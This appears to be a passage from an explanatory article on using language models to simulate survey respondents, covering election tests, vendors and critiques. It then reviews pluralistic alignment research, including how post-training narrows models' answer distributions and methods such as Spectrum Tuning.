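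Accuracy also drops for less common combinations of traits, such as being both Black and Republican. This weakens the case for using simulations in place of people who are hard to reach. Researchers are also least likely to have human answers from these people to check the simulations against.

### The 2026 midterm elections

A weakness of tests on past elections is that the model may have been trained on the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoided this problem by finalizing its predictions for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote.

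Morris, Leff and Enns started from a table that divided the electorate into 21 million cells, each a combination of characteristics. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They then drew 1,000 personas for each state and used GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. This is the same basic idea as in 2023, with a much better model and a more careful mix of people.

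The main measure was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error across races, which gives large misses more weight. The error in each race was how far the predicted margin between the two parties was from the margin in preliminary returns.

| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error towards Republicans, points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
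| Error left after removing that average, points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two (for the simulation, √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0). It suggests that the simulation was only slightly worse than the polls at telling the races apart, and that most of its disadvantage came from leaning further towards Republicans everywhere. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that human pre-election polls generally got the direction of the election right but, like the simulation, understated the Democrats' advantage.

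With only fourteen races in a single election, one extra correct call is not a meaningful difference, and the result does not show that simulations will always lose to polls. Still, the simulation did not match polls taken more than a month before the vote, even though it used a strong model and a detailed picture of the electorate to answer an easy type of question.

Verasight's simulation had its largest errors for young voters, people who had not voted in 2024 and independents, the group for which the BYU study was also least accurate. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 against a large poll of voters, but it made them too small, whereas Pew found simulated differences that were too large. The results may differ because Verasight used the model's probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues had done, which preserves some of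 the uncertainty within each group. Ratto's results suggest that the topic also matters.

### Simulated respondents as a product

Companies were selling simulated opinion well before these tests came out. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported, as a finding about American adults, that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that measures the opinions of AI-generated personas instead of real people (New Statesman, 2026). According to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, Axios later added an editor's note saying that Aaru "is an AI simulation research firm".

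*AI polls are fake polls*, a critical essay on Nate Silver's website, says that Aaru had recently reached a valuation of $1 billion and that silicon sampling is increasingly appearing in public polling. Labelling matters more for the story about trust in doctors than for an election forecast, because election results eventually show whether a forecast was wrong, while no vote will show how many people trust their doctors.

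In a pilot with the start-up Simile, Gallup began interviewing about 1,000 members of its survey panel in depth in autumn 2025 and built a simulated agent from each. It has begun comparing the agents' answers with the panel's for individuals, whole surveys and the population. Gallup says it will consider wider use only if the evidence supports it, and that any such use would require openness about how it generated the data.

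Some comparisons also favour vendors. CMOtech UK, a trade publication, reported on a study in which simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin gave results close to those of human samples. The study also found that the choice of where to recruit human respondents could change a survey's conclusions, which is a reason not to treat any human sample as the truth. Many cheap online polls have serious problems. Pew Research Center warns of bogus respondents, and some real respondents now use language models to write their answers. A simulation might therefore compete with a poor online panel and still be much worse than a good random sample. Random samples cost more because people must be recruited from randomly chosen homes, which Pew says it does by posting letters.

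### Two objections of principle

Better models might reduce all of these errors. Two other objections would remain.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that validating a simulation requires the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. The fidelity check that Argyle and colleagues require has the same problem. A researcher with no human answers to a question must assume that accuracy on other questions carries over to that one, and Verasight's zoning result shows that this assumption can fail badly. Even the Senate simulation relied on Pew's human surveys to get the right mix of Democrats and Republicans.

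Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that a poll measures opinion while a simulation only forecasts it. Verasight likewise calls simulated answers "predictions, not measurements". Pollsters also use statistical models, for instance to weight samples or estimate who will vote, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp. But a poll collects new information from the people who answer. If a scandal changes minds this week, a poll can detect the change, while a model trained last year can at best predict it from a description of the scandal. The objection applies even to an accurate simulation, because its accuracy would depend on opinion continuing to follow patterns the model had already learned.

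Neither objection rules out using simulations to prepare a human study, because the researcher still collects human answers. Anthis, Liu and colleagues argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory work. They say that researchers would have to solve problems including lack of diversity, bias and poor generalisation before using simulations more widely. Even in a pilot, simulations could lead a researcher to drop a question that would have mattered, a risk seen in the BYU mock interviews.

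A more ambitious answer is to collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation. This is the same idea as correcting a model's codes with a sample of human codes. Let f be the simulated answer and Y the real one:

estimate = average of f over everyone + average of (Y − f) over the people interviewed

Suppose a firm has profiles of 20,000 people and interviews a random 1,000 of them. Simulated support for a policy is 58% among all 20,000 and 60% among the 1,000, but only 52% of the 1,000 actually support it. The simulation is therefore 8 points too high among the people interviewed, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 is 50%.

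The correction removes the simulation's average error even if the model is poor, and a good model also makes the estimate more precise. With a very large number of profiles and the best possible weight on the simulated answers, n interviews become as informative as n/(1 − r²) interviews alone, where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. At r = 0.7, 1,000 interviews are equivalent to about 1,960. At r = 0.20, the average that *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found, they are equivalent to about 1,042. Combining the two kinds of data is therefore statistically safe, but twins of that quality would save a researcher only about 40 interviews in every thousand.

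Hullman has also worked on this approach. In *This Human Study Did Not Involve Human Subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish the approach from attempts to make simulated and human answers interchangeable through better prompts or more training. They accept such attempts for exploratory work but argue that these methods lack the statistical guarantees needed to confirm a finding.

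Four of Rytting's co-authors on the 2023 study, Argyle, Busby, Gubler and Wingate, have since written with colleagues about when to trust model output. Their *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) proposes guidelines for deciding whether a model has succeeded or failed at a particular task, and for what researchers may infer from either result. The guidelines address a gap in the 2023 paper, which did not define failure. Lyman et al., who include the same four, compared six open models with and without post-training and concluded that researchers need to choose a model carefully for each project.

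## Helping people who disagree: a chat experiment and the roadmap to pluralistic alignment

Rytting's survey research used language models to predict what people think, but in October 2022 he and seven co-authors used GPT-3 to help people who disagreed talk to each other. Their experiment, with 1,574 participants, paired Americans who wanted stricter gun laws with Americans who did not, and had them discuss the issue in an online chat (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*).

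In randomly chosen pairs, one person received help from GPT-3. At every other turn, GPT-3 offered that person three rewrites of their message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

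Afterwards, people whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they felt heard. They were also more willing to respect opponents' views, by about 2.5 points overall and about 6 points in chats long enough for all four rounds of suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long, so the larger figure is reliable only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed. The people who received the suggestions did not rate their conversations higher, but they too became more willing to respect opponents' views. Views on gun policy changed no more with the assistant than without it.

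The Decoder's *chatbots can improve online political debate* quotes Rytting as saying the suggestions had "significant effects in terms of decreasing divisiveness and increasing conversation quality". The gain in quality was clear only for the partners. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later, which is unsurprising after one chat of about a dozen messages.

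### Three kinds of pluralism

The chat assistant never had to take a position on guns, but a chatbot asked directly has to give some kind of answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024; Rytting is sixth of twelve authors) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the definitions in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. The table shows how each kind of model would respond if 100 people asked it the question separately.

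| Kind of model | Its 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Overton | All 100 present all three positions |
| Steerable, told to put access for people with limited mobility first | All 100 argue from that priority, perhaps for exemptions |
| Distributional | About 50 favour broad expansion, 30 exemptions and 20 no change |
| Not pluralistic, always gives the most popular answer | All 100 favour broad expansion |

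A model can't easily be both Overton and distributional in response to the same prompt, because an Overton response would set out all three positions and few residents would answer that way.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They think this pluralism suits advice, where a model that confidently picks one answer can sway people's judgement.

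The main danger is false balance, in which a model presents a weak view as though it were as well supported as a strong one. The roadmap suggests stating the support for each answer, but notes that models are bad at this. Under its definition, a conclusively verified answer counts as correct, but the roadmap doesn't explain what to do if a fifth of the population rejects that answer. Their view would then qualify as reasonable because it is popular. Developers could exclude it with what the roadmap calls "top-down restrictions", but then whoever writes those restrictions would decide what is reasonable.

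A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. Silicon sampling relies on this ability, with a backstory supplying the perspective. The risk is stereotyping, since a broad label can hide differences among the people it describes. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when a prompt names a group, a model may change its answer to fit a stereotype rather than what people in the group prefer. The exaggerated group differences in Pew's tests look like an example.

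A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Simulating a survey requires this, and algorithmic fidelity nearly requires it for every backstory. But it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match. The city's residents, the whole country and the chatbot's users would all give different percentages. The roadmap does not specify a population, so it does not answer Rytting's question, "To whom are we aligning?" Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic should name the population.

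Matching a population also means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it may not help an individual user much. Someone who asks once about car-free streets gets one answer, and for a fifth of users that answer would make only the case for no change.

### Scoring a model for several people at once

Most benchmarks reduce a model's performance to one score, which hides any trade-offs behind it. Sorensen and colleagues proposed three alternatives:

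- A multi-objective benchmark reports each goal separately, for example helpfulness and harmlessness. One model beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.
- A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can change the balance between goals on request.
- A jury-pluralistic benchmark scores an answer separately for each member of a chosen group, then combines the scores with an explicit rule, known as a welfare function.

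Suppose there are three jurors. Answer A gives them utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and answer B gives each of them 0.6. The roadmap describes a family of welfare functions for combining such numbers:

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is the utility of juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean replaces it there.

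| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Worst-off juror (α = ∞) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Answer A has the higher average, but B scores higher once α is above about 0.2, so even a mild dislike of inequality reverses the result. The formula doesn't determine which α a developer should use, but it makes the choice visible, whereas training on pooled preferences leaves a similar choice unstated.

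The calculation assumes that 0.6 means the same thing to every juror. If one harsh juror never gives more than 0.1 and the others never give less than 0.5, the harsh juror decides every result under the worst-off rule. Some philosophers object more fundamentally that certain values cannot be traded off against each other at all. Sorensen and colleagues accept that trade-off steerable benchmarks, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with that view. Multi-objective benchmarks fit it better because they can leave the scores uncombined, but then they often can't rank two models.

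### Why post-training might narrow a model's answers

The roadmap also made a prediction that the authors could test, that standard post-training reduces distributional pluralism. A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy. If p is the true distribution of answers and q is the model's, this is:

−Σ p log q

It is lowest when q equals p. If half the people who write about car-free streets want a broad expansion, the base model does best by giving that answer a 50% probability.

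Post-training, by contrast, usually rewards answers that people prefer. Suppose each resident approves only of answers that match their own view. A model that answers in the same proportions as the residents gets approval 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while one that always supports broad expansion gets it 50% of the time. Training for approval therefore pushes the model towards the most popular answer. Developers often limit how far post-training can move a model from its base version, which weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it.

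Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first was 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey questions, with answers from both Americans and Japanese people. The second was a 120-item personality test with answers from people around the world. They averaged the probability each model gave to each option over five prompts and compared the result with the human answers.

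Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is:

√(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and higher values mean a worse match. For scale, the distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26.

| Model | US opinion, base | US opinion, post-trained | Personality, base | Personality, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
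| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA (two post-trained versions) | 0.38 | 0.41 and 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.32 and 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Every post-trained model was further from American opinion than its base model, and even the base models were all further from it than the Japanese public was.

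GPT-3 on the personality test was the one exception. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 models, so the researchers tested two replacements, but they could not confirm that these were a base model and its post-trained version. They advise caution about both GPT-3 results.

Much of the change was in how widely the models spread their answers. Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. LLaMA2 13B's answers averaged 1.19 before post-training and 0.51 after, so the base model spread its answers a little too widely and the post-trained model far too narrowly.

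To see how much of the match came from spread alone, the researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the entropy the same but discards the information about which answers the model favoured. With shuffled answers, the distance from American opinion rose after post-training from 0.51 to 0.67 for LLaMA2 13B and from 0.45 to 0.61 for Gemma. Both increases are 0.16, the same as without shuffling. This rough comparison suggests that post-training mainly made the models concentrate on one answer and left their information about which answers are popular mostly intact.

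### Consequences for silicon samples

Newer models show the same problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Qwen's base models improved over successive generations, but the gap between them and the post-trained versions grew.

The 2023 silicon samples came from GPT-3, a base model, while many later tests used post-trained models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4o. Some of the later failures, especially simulated answers that vary too little, may therefore come from post-training rather than the basic method. Post-training can't explain all of them, since GPT-3 also got many answer shares badly wrong in the BYU group's mock interviews.

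Sampling more often isn't enough to fix the problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that on more than half of the questions in an opinion benchmark, post-trained models kept giving the same answer for the same persona. The underlying probabilities were also concentrated on one option, so reading them directly, as the BYU group did, would not help much. But asking a model to describe the whole distribution of answers at once produced less than half the error of adding up simulated individuals.

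This could be a better way to estimate a poll result, but it gives up part of what silicon samples were for, because a description of the answers to one question doesn't show how the same people would answer another. A researcher who wants to know whether churchgoers discuss politics more would still need simulated individuals or a description of both answers together.

### Training for variety

In October 2025, six of Rytting's coauthors on the roadmap published a method for reducing the damage, without him. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, such as predicting one person's survey responses or drawing numbers from a random process. Each training text describes a task, then gives a series of examples in random order. They trained a base model to predict only the answers in these texts.

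Before the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers in the right proportions. After that, it can use earlier answers to adjust to the particular person or process.

They tested the method on three models. The figures below are Jensen-Shannon divergences for GlobalOpinionQA, and lower is better. These are squared distances, so they aren't directly comparable with the roadmap's numbers.

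| Model | Base | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The improvement over base models is modest, but the tuned models are easier to use. They put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models. They also gave more varied answers than ordinary post-trained models. From a task description alone, the tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, while the standard post-trained version produced 6.

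The same study found that standard post-training also makes models harder to steer with examples. On tasks where a model had to adapt to a particular person or source, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7.

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning do worse than ordinary chat models on general tasks and often fail to follow exact instructions, such as a request for an answer in five words. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters. It remains unclear whether one model can be both an excellent chatbot and a good imitation of a varied population. Many companies also restrict access to their base models, so outside researchers can't apply the method to those models.

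### How many views fit in one answer

Post-training seems to help with Overton pluralism, at least on simple questions. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked versions of Llama 2 each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions five times. The base model mostly argued for one side in each answer, so its variety came from differences between answers, while the chat version mostly presented both sides in the same answer.

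Most disagreements have more than two sides, and few researchers have tested whether models cover those sides. In a review of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none analyzed countries or social groups separately.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans for their views on three questions each, from a set of 60. Participants voted on one another's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people into viewpoints. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

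On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints. The best, DeepSeek V3, covered 42%, and all eight together covered 69%. On gun control, the subject of the BYU group's chat experiment, participants split into six groups by viewpoint. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, and about two-thirds of participants held one of those two.

These scores may be too low. Each question had only about 60 respondents, and a "viewpoint" could belong to a single person, far less than the significant share of the population in the roadmap's definition. But weighting viewpoints by the number of people who held them raised the average only to 48%, so rare opinions don't explain most of the shortfall. People may also rate an answer poorly if it describes their view fairly but gives equal space to views they dislike.

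To score newer models without recruiting more people, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro simulate the participants, predicting how each would rate an answer from what they had written and how they had rated other answers. On the 15 political questions, GPT-5.1 scored 33% and Gemini 3 Pro 19%. In a check against human data, the predicted ratings put models in nearly the same order as the human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.88. For individuals, the predictions were only slightly better than using the average of the person's other ratings, with an average error of 0.66 points on the five-point scale compared with 0.70.

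*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims when the user had stated a belief. Someone who mentions their own opinion before asking about gun laws may therefore hear less of what their opponents think.
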